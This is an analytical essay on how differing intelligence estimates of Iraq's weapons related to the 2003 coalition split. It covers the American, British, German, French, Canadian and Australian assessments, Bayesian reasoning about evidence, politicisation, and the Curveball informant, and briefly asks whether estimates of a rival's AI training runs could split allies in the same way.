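# Intelligence disputes over a rival's capabilities as a cause of coalition splits

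## The split over Iraq in 2003 and the terms needed to explain it

Allies often have to decide whether to act together against a rival before they know what weapons or laboratories it has. These are behind closed borders, and each ally's intelligence service has its own incomplete evidence. Governments that interpret the evidence differently may disagree about whether to act. A coalition split occurs when one or more allies refuse to join an action that other allies take against a rival, or openly try to block it.

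The standard modern case is the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States and Britain justified the war mainly by the weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons) that they believed Saddam Hussein's government was hiding. France and Germany, both American allies in NATO, refused to take part and campaigned against the war at the United Nations. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. But at least one prominent opponent of the war had also thought that Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons, and the allies already disagreed over who could authorise a war months before the United States presented its evidence to the Security Council, so different beliefs about the weapons do not fully explain the split.

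### From Resolution 1441 to the invasion

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and UN inspectors went in to check. Inspections stopped in December 1998, and Iraq then refused to readmit the inspectors. In September 2002 President George W. Bush took the matter back to the UN. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, found that he did so knowing that Britain, whose support he wanted, could not otherwise take part in military action.

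After eight weeks of negotiation, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reproduces the text. The Council held that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it a "final opportunity to comply", demanded a complete declaration of its weapons programmes within thirty days, and warned of "serious consequences". UNMOVIC, a UN commission, would inspect for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear work.

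Members interpreted this text in incompatible ways when they voted for it. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the drafters deliberately left open how serious a failure would count as a further breach, who would decide that one had occurred, and whether the use of force would need a second resolution. On the morning of the vote, before any inspectors had returned, France's representative welcomed the removal of "automaticity", meaning that a breach would not by itself lead to war. The American representative said the same morning that nothing in the resolution stopped any state from defending itself against Iraq or enforcing UN resolutions.

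Inspections resumed on 27 November. Iraq, which denied having any prohibited weapons, delivered a declaration of about 12,200 pages on 7 December. The American government concluded from the declaration that Saddam Hussein would not take his final opportunity. According to the Inquiry, it reached this conclusion before the inspectors had properly begun their work. When Bush met Tony Blair, the British prime minister, on 31 January 2003, the campaign already had a possible start date of "around 10 March".

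The most famous presentation of the evidence therefore came after the military timetable had taken shape. On 5 February Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, showed the Security Council satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and cited human informants. He assured the members that "solid sources" stood behind every statement (White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, 2003). Aita (2003) reported in *Security Council United on Need to Disarm Iraq* that members seemed united on disarming Iraq and differed on how much more time to give it. Aita was writing for an American government news service, which had reason to stress the unity, but the French, German and Russian governments also put their position in terms of time and method, so the reaction did not divide neatly between those who believed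 the evidence and those who doubted it.

On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, under which the Council would find that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. France, Germany and Russia responded with a memorandum in which they called full disarmament "the imperative objective", sought to achieve it through inspections, and held that the conditions for using force did not exist. On 5 March France, Germany and Russia said they would not allow a resolution authorising force to pass. Two days later the inspectors told the Council that Iraqi co-operation was increasing, and the sponsors circulated a revised draft with a deadline of 17 March.

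A resolution needed nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. *IRAQ*, a briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, reports that the draft never attracted more than four votes. The Inquiry records that Powell privately counted seven on 10 March. Both counts were short of nine, and Jacques Chirac, the French president, had announced that France would vote no in any case. The sponsors withdrew the draft on 17 March. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq, the House of Commons approved British participation by 412 votes to 149, and the invasion began on 20 March.

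The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991. It also found no stocks of biological agents and no substantial stocks of chemical ones. The commission Bush appointed to explain the error reviewed each of the American judgements in its *Case Study* of Iraq. It concluded that the intelligence services had been right about almost nothing except that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit.

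### Who joined and who refused

According to CFR, only Britain, Australia and Poland sent combat troops alongside the Americans. The Bush administration kept a list of governments that publicly supported the war, to show that it was not acting alone. As of 3 April 2003 the list had 49 names, including the United States. It measures political support, not military help (Palau and the Marshall Islands are on it), but it still shows how the European Union and NATO split. It includes six of the EU's fifteen members at the time (Britain, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) and twelve of NATO's nineteen, counting the United States. The seven NATO members missing from it are France, Germany, Belgium, Canada, Greece, Luxembourg and Norway.

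Europe had divided publicly well before the invasion. On 30 January 2003, newspapers across the continent carried *Europe And America Must Stand United*, an appeal for solidarity with the United States signed by José María Aznar of Spain, Durão Barroso of Portugal and the leaders of Italy, Britain, Denmark, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Agence Europe's *eu/iraq/united states* (2003) credits the initiative to Aznar and notes that five of the eight signatories led EU governments. France and Germany did not sign. RFE/RL's *Europe/U.S.: Split Highlighted As Eight European Leaders Back U.S. On Iraq* (2003) concluded that the EU's common foreign policy existed largely on paper.

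It is less clear how much the eight had committed themselves to. The Globalist's opinion piece *Europe is Still United* pointed out that the signatories expressed confidence in the Security Council, and argued that on most points they were closer to Paris and Berlin than to the American hawks. That reading probably goes too far for Blair, who had already offered Bush ground forces for planning purposes, but it is a fair reason not to count every signature as support for invasion.

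A second declaration came on the day of Powell's speech from the Vilnius Group, the foreign ministers of Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. They called his evidence "compelling". VOA's *Vilnius Ten Supports Action* (2003) reported that they also declared themselves ready to contribute to a coalition to enforce Iraq's disarmament. Yet Croatia and Slovenia are not on the April list of supporters. They may have been among the governments that backed the war on condition that Washington did not name them. If they were not, they accepted the evidence but withheld support for the war.

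France and Germany were the allies whose refusal to join the war mattered most. Russia and China opposed it too, but neither was an American ally, so their opposition was not a coalition split. The governments that joined were also divided internally. Robin Cook, a senior British minister, resigned from Blair's cabinet on 17 March over the decision to fight.

### Possession, danger and remedy

Cook's reasons show why it is too blunt to ask only whether someone believed the intelligence. He told Parliament that Iraq probably had biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions, but he doubted that it could deliver them against a city. He observed that Iraq had held them since the 1980s and asked why war had become urgent while inspectors were in the country and holding Saddam Hussein's ambitions in check. He largely agreed with Blair that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but he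 rejected the conclusions Blair drew from that.

Governments in a coalition can disagree about three separate questions: whether the rival has the capability (possession), whether the capability threatens them (danger), and whether the proposed action is the right response (remedy). A government can agree that the rival has the capability but still dispute the danger or the remedy.

Blair's case for war depended heavily on the fear that terrorists might one day obtain weapons of mass destruction from a hostile regime. British intelligence assessors agreed with him that Iraq had such weapons, but did not think it was likely to pass them on. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that their assessments gave no basis for treating Iraq itself as that kind of threat.

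Something similar may have been true between governments. On 20 February 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, suggested to Blair that Iraq might not have many weapons of mass destruction. Blair replied that even French and German intelligence were sure Iraq had them. Blix answered that the two services seemed unsure about the alleged mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Blair was arguing a case, and his remark is only second-hand evidence of what the French and German services thought. But if he was roughly right, the governments that fell out in March held similar views on whether Iraq had the weapons.

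Two hypothetical allies, Northland and Southland, both think it 80 percent likely that a rival has a hidden stock of nerve gas. Northland thinks a ruler with such a stock has a one in four chance of using it against the allies within ten years. Southland thinks fear of retaliation will restrain him and puts the chance at one in a hundred. Multiplying each ally's two probabilities gives an estimated risk of a gas attack of 20 percent for Northland and 0.8 percent for Southland, so Northland wants to invade and Southland does not.

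A defector then arrives with convincing documents, and both allies raise their estimate of the chance that the rival has the gas to 95 percent. Northland's estimate of the risk rises to about 24 percent and Southland's to 0.95 percent. Better evidence about the gas does almost nothing to bring the allies together, because they never disagreed about whether the rival had it.

Suppose instead that Southland comes to share Northland's fear. The two can still disagree about how to respond. Southland may think that inspectors could find most of the stockpile and that only an invasion would make the ruler use it. British assessors made a similar judgment about Iraq, which they thought was likely to resort to terrorism only if it was attacked and the regime's survival was at stake.

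### Estimates, priors and the fears of allies

Governments rely largely on their intelligence services to tell them whether a rival has a given capability. The services answer in an intelligence estimate, which is a written judgement about something they cannot observe directly, with a stated or implied degree of certainty. In an October 2002 estimate, for example, most American intelligence agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

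Any estimate starts from a prior, the probability that an analyst or government gives to a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. American analysts based theirs on Iraq's record. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden whole programmes from inspectors, and never accounted for stocks it had once declared. That record made a high prior reasonable, as the commission's *Case Study* accepts. The *Case Study* objects that the starting hypothesis "hardened into a presumption" that contrary evidence could no longer change.

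How far a piece of evidence ought to move anyone depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could serve in centrifuges for enriching uranium. They also matched, in size and material, the tubes of a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared in 1996. Say, with invented figures, that an Iraq with a secret centrifuge programme would have sought such tubes with a probability of 90 percent, and an Iraq with only rockets to build with a probability of 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. The rule for combining it with a prior is

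odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

An analyst who began at even odds (50 percent) would move to 1.5 to 1 (60 percent), a modest shift for evidence that most of the American agencies called "compelling".

Possession, danger and remedy all concern the rival, but allies also have two opposing fears about each other. The first is entrapment, the fear of being drawn into a partner's war, which Cook expressed when he warned that the United States was pushing Britain into conflict too quickly. The second is abandonment, the fear of being left without the partner's support. Blair's government worried that vital co-operation with Washington would suffer if Britain held back over Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry thought this fear legitimate but exaggerated, and noted that French and German opposition did not appear to have damaged their relations with the United States for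 long. Either fear can determine an ally's decision, whatever its analysts believe about the rival's weapons.

### Two questions

The dispute over evidence caused the split of 2003 if the French and German governments would have joined the war, or at least stopped obstructing it, had they accepted everything Powell told the Security Council. Otherwise, the argument about evidence hid a disagreement about danger, law or war itself. The answer may differ between the two governments.

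The other question is whether estimates of a rival's work on artificial intelligence would divide a coalition in the same way. A training run is the period of computation in which developers produce an AI model from data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A government might suspect that a rival is carrying out a very large training run in an undisclosed data centre, and ask its allies to join in sanctions, sabotage or more severe measures. The allies would then have to judge a capability that none of them could observe directly. Better ways of detecting training runs might keep them together if disputed evidence was what split the coalition in 2003. But if that split came from disagreement over how dangerous Iraq was and what to do about it, allies could agree on the size of a training run and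 still refuse to act together.

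## How intelligence services estimated Iraq's weapons, and why they differed

The most detailed American assessment of Iraq's weapons before the war was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002. An NIE gives the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can add a dissent to the text. Congress received this one shortly before voting on the use of force. British, German, French, Canadian and Australian services also assessed Iraq's weapons in the two years before the invasion. Some worked from nearly the same reports as the Americans but reached different conclusions.

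### The American estimate

According to the *Case Study*, most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade, though it was unlikely to have one before 2007 to 2009. The agencies also judged that Iraq was producing mustard gas and nerve agents again and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes. Pollack (2004), in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, quotes their judgement that most parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were "larger and more advanced" than before the 1991 Gulf War. They also believed that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents, and small unmanned aircraft that were probably meant to deliver them.

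The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast. They had low confidence in their ability to say when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, whether he would attack the United States secretly, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The case for war depended on the danger Iraq posed as well as on its possession of weapons, and the agencies were least sure about the danger.

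Even the judgements about possession were based on little evidence. The political scientist Joshua Rovner notes in an essay for FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, that no earlier estimate had stated outright that Iraq possessed biological weapons. The judgement that Iraq could produce them without foreign help came from a defector with questionable motives and an article in a scientific journal. One informant, code-named Curveball, had fabricated nearly all the information about the mobile plants.

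Three parts of the American government dissented on particular points. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissented most broadly. *Intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2003), a report by Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD, reprinted INR's wording. INR wrote that Iraq might be pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, but that the activities INR had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was. INR also thought the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa was "highly dubious". The Department of Energy disagreed with the majority about the aluminium tubes, and the Air Force thought the small unmanned aircraft were mainly for reconnaissance. None of the three disputed the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

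### The aluminium tubes

The majority's nuclear judgement depended heavily on the tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, at high speed inside a tube. The heavier atoms drift outwards, so the gas near the centre has a higher share of the lighter atoms that a bomb needs. Both the spinning tube and the body of an artillery rocket must be very strong, and Iraq had declared an artillery rocket with matching tubes.

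Most agencies reasoned that the tubes could work in a centrifuge and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear programme. The *Case Study* objected that analysts who asked only whether the tubes *could* serve in centrifuges had set aside the evidence that they suited rockets better. In terms of the likelihood ratio, these analysts estimated how probable the purchase was if Iraq was building centrifuges, but neglected how probable it was if Iraq was building rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called the explanation a "cover story" and treated it as further support for their theory. It is hard to think of anything Iraq could have said about the tubes that would have counted against that theory.

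The Department of Energy, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge experts, judged that the tubes were probably not part of a nuclear programme. INR was not persuaded that the tubes were meant for centrifuges either. Energy still agreed with the majority, based on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but INR did not.

Energy's position is consistent, even though the majority treated the tubes as its main evidence, because the tubes make little difference to an analyst who already thinks a nuclear programme is very likely. In the invented example given earlier, the tubes had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An analyst who started at 80 percent would move to 86 percent after counting the tubes and stay at 80 percent after rejecting them.

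The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq's effort to make 81-millimetre rockets best explained its purchases of aluminium tubes. It found no evidence that Iraq had intended the tubes for centrifuges.

### From missing records to presumed stockpiles

Much of what the services believed about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons came from the inspections of the 1990s. Between 1991 and 1998 the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), the predecessor of UNMOVIC, tried to account for each type of weapon. It started from what Iraq said it had made or imported, subtracted what Iraq had used and what inspectors could confirm as destroyed, and listed the rest as unaccounted for.

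Iraq had made estimating its weapons very difficult. In 1991 it destroyed many of them itself, by demolition and melting, with no inspectors present, and it got rid of its records on biological weapons. Until 1995, it denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. Inspectors digging through the remains could not count the weapons that had been destroyed.

Figures collected by the Parliamentary Joint Committee show that the gaps varied widely in size. Iraq declared 412.5 tonnes of bulk chemical agent in January 1991 and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 411, which left 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX that Iraq said it had thrown away. About 550 filled chemical munitions were also unaccounted for. Iraq's figures for biological agents were so unreliable that UNSCOM could not calculate a remainder, so it worked from growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. At least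 520 kilograms of one such nutrient, yeast extract, were missing, enough to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax.

That number is an estimate of how much anthrax Iraq could have made from an ingredient that nobody could trace, not evidence that the anthrax existed. UNSCOM had also listed as unaccounted for 157 bombs that Iraq said it had filled with biological agents and then destroyed. After inspections resumed in November 2002, UNMOVIC confirmed that 128 of them had been destroyed, so most of that gap had been a lack of proof that Iraq was telling the truth.

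Estimators nevertheless inferred Iraq's current stocks from gaps in the evidence and old totals. Rovner points out that no American estimate before the NIE had put Iraq's chemical stockpile above 100 tonnes. The agencies based the NIE's upper figure of 500 tonnes on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 war, not on new information.

British officials did something similar. The Iraq Inquiry found that the government's figures for unaccounted-for material were extrapolations from UNSCOM's records, and that officials had warned that precise figures were "inherently difficult" to reach. In March 2002 a new calculation lowered the figure for missing precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. Tim Dowse, who headed the Foreign Office's non-proliferation department, suggested that if the public figures had to change, the government might state how many warheads or rockets the chemicals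 could fill instead of giving tonnes. He wrote that this would have more impact on the public, though it would not "hoodwink a real expert". The government published revised figures in May, and ministers increasingly used them as the benchmark for judging Iraq. Iraq could meet that benchmark only by producing the material or proving that it had been destroyed, so it could fail even if it was hiding nothing.

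### What analysts made of finding nothing

The services had good reasons to suspect concealment. In November 1990 American analysts had seen no co-ordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a programme far larger than any service had estimated. This influenced American assessments for years.

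In 1997 American nuclear analysts judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb. According to the *Case Study*, they had no firm evidence that work had restarted and admitted they could not tell whether that period had already begun. The NIE's dates of 2007 to 2009 are five to seven years after 2002.

An analyst should change his mind less after a fruitless search if he thinks the other side is good at hiding. Suppose two analysts both think it 80 percent likely that Iraq has an active programme, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a search finds nothing. If there were no programme, the search would be certain to find nothing. The first analyst thinks a real programme needs so much equipment that a search would miss it only 30 percent of the time. His likelihood ratio is therefore 0.3, which lowers the odds to 1.2 to 1, or 55 percent. The second thinks Iraq hides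 things so well that a search would miss the programme 95 percent of the time. His ratio is 0.95, which lowers his estimate only to 79 percent. After three such independent searches, the first analyst is at about 10 percent and the second at 77.

Both analysts have done the arithmetic correctly. Their disagreement about Iraq's skill at concealment is enough to make their estimates diverge as the same empty reports come in. But the second analyst cannot justifiably become more confident that Iraq has a programme because a search found nothing, since a programme can only make an empty search less likely. The commission found that some American analysts came close to doing this when they took information that contradicted their view as evidence that Iraq was still hiding its weapons.

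Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was a different kind of evidence, and analysts were right to give it weight, but Australia's Office of National Assessments (ONA) gave it too much. On 6 February 2003, the day after Powell's speech, ONA wrote that his presentation confirmed that Iraq had the weapons, because its concealment was "otherwise inexplicable". Pollack has suggested that Saddam Hussein may have feared that the Kurds and Shiites, and even the Sunni elites who supported him, would turn on him if he openly gave up his weapons. Pollack was writing after the invasion, when the obstruction needed another explanation, but the idea that a dictator might fear his own subjects was already familiar in 2002. If an Iraq without weapons also had reasons to obstruct inspectors, the obstruction was weaker evidence than ONA assumed.

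### What the public versions left out

In early October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, drawing on the NIE. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The CIA had removed "we judge" and "we assess" from five of the main findings, presenting estimates as facts.

| Subject | Classified NIE | Public paper |
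|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" |
| Possible biological targets | No mention of the United States in this passage | "including potentially against the US Homeland" |
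| Gaps in knowledge | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | Omitted |
| Disagreement | Named agencies set out their dissents | "Most analysts" believe or assess |

The public paper omitted the table of confidence levels. It also omitted the judgement that Iraq seemed, for the time being, to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States, and would probably attempt them only if it feared that an attack threatening the regime was imminent. Readers of the public paper could not have known that the agencies thought an invasion was the thing most likely to provoke the attacks it was supposed to prevent. The CIA also removed a judgement that would have made Iraq look more dangerous, that it had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. But overall, the cuts hid the agencies' doubts from the public during the debate on the war.

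The British government had published its own dossier on 24 September. Blair's foreword, which Index on Censorship quotes, stated that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. British estimates came from the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a body of senior officials who assessed reports from all the services, and were usually worded more carefully than the foreword.

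Some specialists objected to the dossier before it was published. Brian Jones, who ran a branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that dealt with these weapons, later testified that his chemical weapons expert could not point to solid evidence of production. His staff also objected to the claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, which came second-hand from a single source. They preferred "intelligence suggests" to the dossier's "we judge", but did not ask for the claim to be removed. Officials answered that new intelligence supported the dossier's wording but was too sensitive for these analysts to see.

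The government's press office, by contrast, wanted the dossier to make a stronger case. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, sent John Scarlett, the chairman of the JIC, sixteen suggestions, most of them for stronger wording. One concerned the word "may" in the 45-minute claim, and Scarlett replied that he had tightened the language. Another member of Blair's press staff thought the dossier should put more emphasis on the fact that its "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence. The officials did not accept every exaggeration. A draft foreword from June described Iraq as "nearing completion of nuclear weapons", but a later version went back to describing it as seeking them.

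Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that nobody had compromised the JIC's independence, but criticised the dossier for not making clear that Iraq could not threaten Britain itself, and for leaving out the limited context of the 45-minute claim. Lord Hutton, who investigated the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, thought that Scarlett might have been "subconsciously influenced", according to the British Academy. The Iraq Inquiry said it was a mistake to combine a JIC assessment and a ministerial case for action in one document, because they have different purposes. A JIC assessment uses careful language so that nobody puts more weight on the evidence than it can bear.

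### Germany and France

The German estimate is the most surprising, because Germany refused to join the war. In February 2001 the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) briefed selected correspondents on Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Threat Growing, Germans Say*, the BND thought Iraq might be able to threaten its neighbours with nuclear weapons in three years and to fire a missile as far as Europe by 2005. The BND also had evidence that Iraq was working harder to produce chemical weapons and buying more of the ingredients for biological ones abroad.

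The BND's February 2001 estimate of three years pointed to early 2004, well before the NIE's range. Pollack called the BND's view the "bleakest" of any service. But the estimate reached the public through a press briefing, without stated confidence levels, and predated the NIE by twenty months. It shows that German intelligence was not especially relaxed about Iraq, but it does not establish what the BND was telling the German government in the winter of 2002–03.

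The sources seem to conflict on France. Pollack lists it among the countries whose intelligence services held views similar to the American one. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *U.S. Allies Were Not Persuaded By U.S. Assertions on Iraq WMD* cites a report from September 2002 in which agents of the DGSE, the French foreign intelligence service, contradicted the CIA and saw no nuclear threat from Iraq "at this time".

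Most of this conflict disappears when each kind of weapon is considered separately. The DGSE's reported view concerned only nuclear weapons. Pollack's evidence for France is Chirac's February 2003 remark about Iraq's "probable possession of weapons of mass destruction", which does not distinguish between kinds of weapon. A government could easily believe that Iraq probably had some chemical shells but no nuclear programme worth fearing. If Pollack meant to include the nuclear programme, the report of the DGSE's view does contradict him, and on that point I would trust it over a president's general remark.

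 Neither source gives a French estimate of chemical or biological stocks.

### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia are a better test of why services differed, because their analysts saw much of what the Americans saw. Both countries belonged to the Five Eyes, an arrangement for sharing intelligence with the United States, Britain and New Zealand.

Canada's main assessment office, the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, co-ordinated a paper on Iraq's weapons at the end of August 2002. Alan Barnes, then director of its Middle East and Africa division, described the paper in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. The analysts could not be certain that Iraq had destroyed everything it had in 1991, but thought that any remaining chemical agents or missiles would be few and probably unusable. They saw no convincing sign of new chemical production. They could not settle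 the question of biological weapons, which are easier to hide, and did not rule out that Iraq had access to smallpox.

They judged that a serious nuclear programme would require a far wider range of equipment and raw materials than the scattered purchases the Americans cited, and that Iraq would struggle to hide all of it. The first analyst in the example above reasoned the same way.

The Canadians and Americans had largely the same information, so Barnes attributes the difference between their estimates to assumptions and political pressure. Many American analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his programmes as soon as possible. The Canadians assumed that he wanted to rebuild them eventually and might have suspended them in the meantime, so they could take a lack of evidence as a possible sign that nothing was happening. Barnes was defending his own office's work. His account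 also relies partly on the memories of the people involved, because the Canadian government has only partly released the assessments.

Australia had two assessment agencies, ONA and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO). About 97 percent of their intelligence on Iraq came from partners abroad. In a joint assessment in July 2002, they suspected that Iraq had small stocks of chemical and biological agents and called the evidence of a nuclear effort "patchy and inconclusive". Their assessments diverged from mid-September.

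ONA changed its position abruptly. On 12 September it saw "no firm evidence" of new chemical or biological production. A day later, in an unclassified compilation that ministers used for their speeches, it judged that Iraq was "highly likely" to have such weapons. The compilation omitted the disagreement among American agencies about the aluminium tubes, which the July assessment had mentioned. ONA was again cautious about the tubes in a comment on the British dossier on 20 September, but its later assessments became firmer. By 31 January 2003 it had concluded that Saddam Hussein "must have WMD".

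DIO stayed closer to the July position. It thought Iraq probably kept a limited chemical stockpile and some biological agents, but at the end of December it reported no known production of either. It assessed that Iraq had no nuclear weapons and, in the worst case, might build a crude one by 2006 to 2008. It also expected a ballistic missile attack with chemical or biological agents to cause only limited casualties.

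The Parliamentary Joint Committee saw only extracts from the assessments, so the contrast may be somewhat less sharp than it appears. ONA may also have been responding to new intelligence. Reports increased tenfold from September, but only 22 percent came from sources with a record of reliability. The rest gave ONA little reason to become so much more certain.

The table sets the estimates beside what the Iraq Survey Group found. The German and French entries come from press reports.

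| Service | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| US majority, October 2002 | Programme restarted; bomb probable by end of decade | Has agents and mobile plants | Production resumed; 100–500 tonnes |
| US State Department (INR) | Evidence inadequate | No dissent | No dissent |
| US Department of Energy | Programme restarted; tubes probably not part of it | No dissent | No dissent |
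| Britain (JIC), to March 2002 | No bomb while sanctions remain effective | Some stocks kept; could resume production undetected | Some stocks kept; could resume production undetected |
| Germany (BND), February 2001 | Possible threat to neighbours in three years | Buying more ingredients | Increasing efforts to produce |
| France (DGSE), September 2002 | No threat at the time | Not reported | Not reported |
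| Canada, August 2002 | Unconvinced by evidence of activity | Unresolved; smallpox not ruled out | No convincing sign of production; any remnants very small |
| Australia (ONA), from mid-September 2002 | Ambition remains; tubes may be for enrichment | Highly likely to have weapons | Highly likely to have weapons |
| Australia (DIO), from mid-September 2002 | No weapons; crude bomb by 2006–2008 at worst | Agents probably kept; no known production | Limited stockpile probable; no known production |
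| Iraq Survey Group, after the invasion | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 | No stockpiles or mobile plants | No substantial stockpiles; no credible sign of renewed production |

### How much politics explains

Critics of the war often argue that governments pushed their services into these errors. Rovner's essay for FPRI makes the most careful version of this argument. He defines politicisation as manipulating intelligence to fit policy. It can be direct, when officials bully analysts, or indirect, when they signal which answers they would welcome. He thinks the indirect kind mattered in 2002. American officials repeatedly asked the same questions, and some analysts concluded that the officials wanted a particular answer.

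Rovner's best evidence is when the estimates changed. Until mid-2002, American and British analysts suspected that Iraq had kept a small quantity of weapons, and were open about how little they knew. Their estimates then became larger and firmer, although the underlying information had hardly improved. Publishing the estimates made them harder to revise, because the services would have had to admit a mistake in public. Rovner finds that neither the Americans nor the British seriously reconsidered when inspectors returned and reported no revived programmes.

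The American commission disagreed. It found no evidence of political pressure on the estimates, and analysts told it without exception that pressure had never changed their judgements. This is good evidence that analysts were not bullied, but weaker evidence against indirect pressure, because people cannot reliably report influences they did not notice.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the American estimate would not have been very different in another political climate. He acknowledged several instances of pressure. But services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes, and they had no reason to please Bush. The pressure was also strongest over Iraq's alleged links with al-Qaeda, where the CIA resisted it. Pollack adds that American analysts had already concluded in the late 1990s that Iraq was rebuilding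 its programmes, when President Clinton was trying to broker peace between Israel and the Palestinians and did not want to hear that Iraq was becoming more dangerous. Pollack had his own reason to prefer this explanation, since he had argued for an invasion in a 2002 book, but the analysts did reach their conclusion before Bush took office.

Australia's case shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. ONA and DIO served the same government and received largely the same reports, yet only ONA's language hardened sharply. ONA checked the prime minister's speeches on Iraq, and the parliamentary committee, quoted by Sam Adams Associates for Integrity in Intelligence, thought ONA might have been responding, at least unconsciously, to "policy running strong". But DIO may simply have known more about what old chemical shells could still do. It had 49 analysts working on weapons and defence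 systems, while ONA had three people covering Iraq along with other subjects.

The Canadian case does not isolate the effect of politics on the estimates either. Barnes found no pressure from ministers, but some officials pressed his analysts to move closer to the American view because they feared for Canada's access to American intelligence. The analysts did not change their conclusions.

Jervis is probably right about the basic error. The belief that Iraq still had something predated the campaign for war, and even DIO shared it. Politics better explains why estimates became firmer in the second half of 2002 and why the public versions contained so little of the doubt.

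These estimates do not match the sides that governments took in March 2003. The BND had given the earliest date for an Iraqi bomb, but Germany refused to fight. Australia sent troops even though DIO saw no sign of new production. Canada's analysts were doubtful and Canada stayed out, but Sayle (2010) found in *But he has nothing on at all!* that their advice only reinforced a decision Prime Minister Jean Chrétien had made early in the crisis.

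## How evidence passed between allies and inspectors

Most of the services that assessed Iraq's weapons had collected little of the evidence themselves. Australia's agencies got nearly all of theirs from partners, and the Americans relied on another country's informant for their main claim about biological weapons. A service that receives a report from a partner usually gets a summary of what the informant said. It cannot question him and may not learn his name. From late November 2002, UN inspectors also provided evidence, which was available to every member of the Security Council and increasingly contradicted the shared intelligence.

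### Curveball

Curveball, the informant who made up the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants, was an Iraqi named Rafid al-Janabi. Germany gave him asylum in 2000, according to the former IAEA inspector Robert Kelley in *Twenty years ago in Iraq*, published by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. Al-Janabi told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer who had worked on factories mounted on lorries and had been present when an accident killed twelve technicians in 1998. The BND could question him repeatedly and look for contradictions, but the supervisors and colleagues who could have exposed him were in Iraq.

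The BND sent its accounts of these interviews to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the Pentagon's intelligence agency that collects reports from human informants. The BND refused to let the Americans meet the source, saying he would not speak to Americans. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 of his reports in Washington. According to the *Case Study*, it made no attempt to check whether he was honest. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and considered the information validated if analysts believed it.

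Satellite images confirmed that some of the buildings described by Curveball, an Iraqi defector, existed, and American contractors established that his design for a mobile plant would work. Neither check could show that Iraq had built such a plant or that he had worked in one. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that images of his alleged site showed a wall across the path the vehicles were supposed to take. The CIA's analysts set aside this evidence against his account and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

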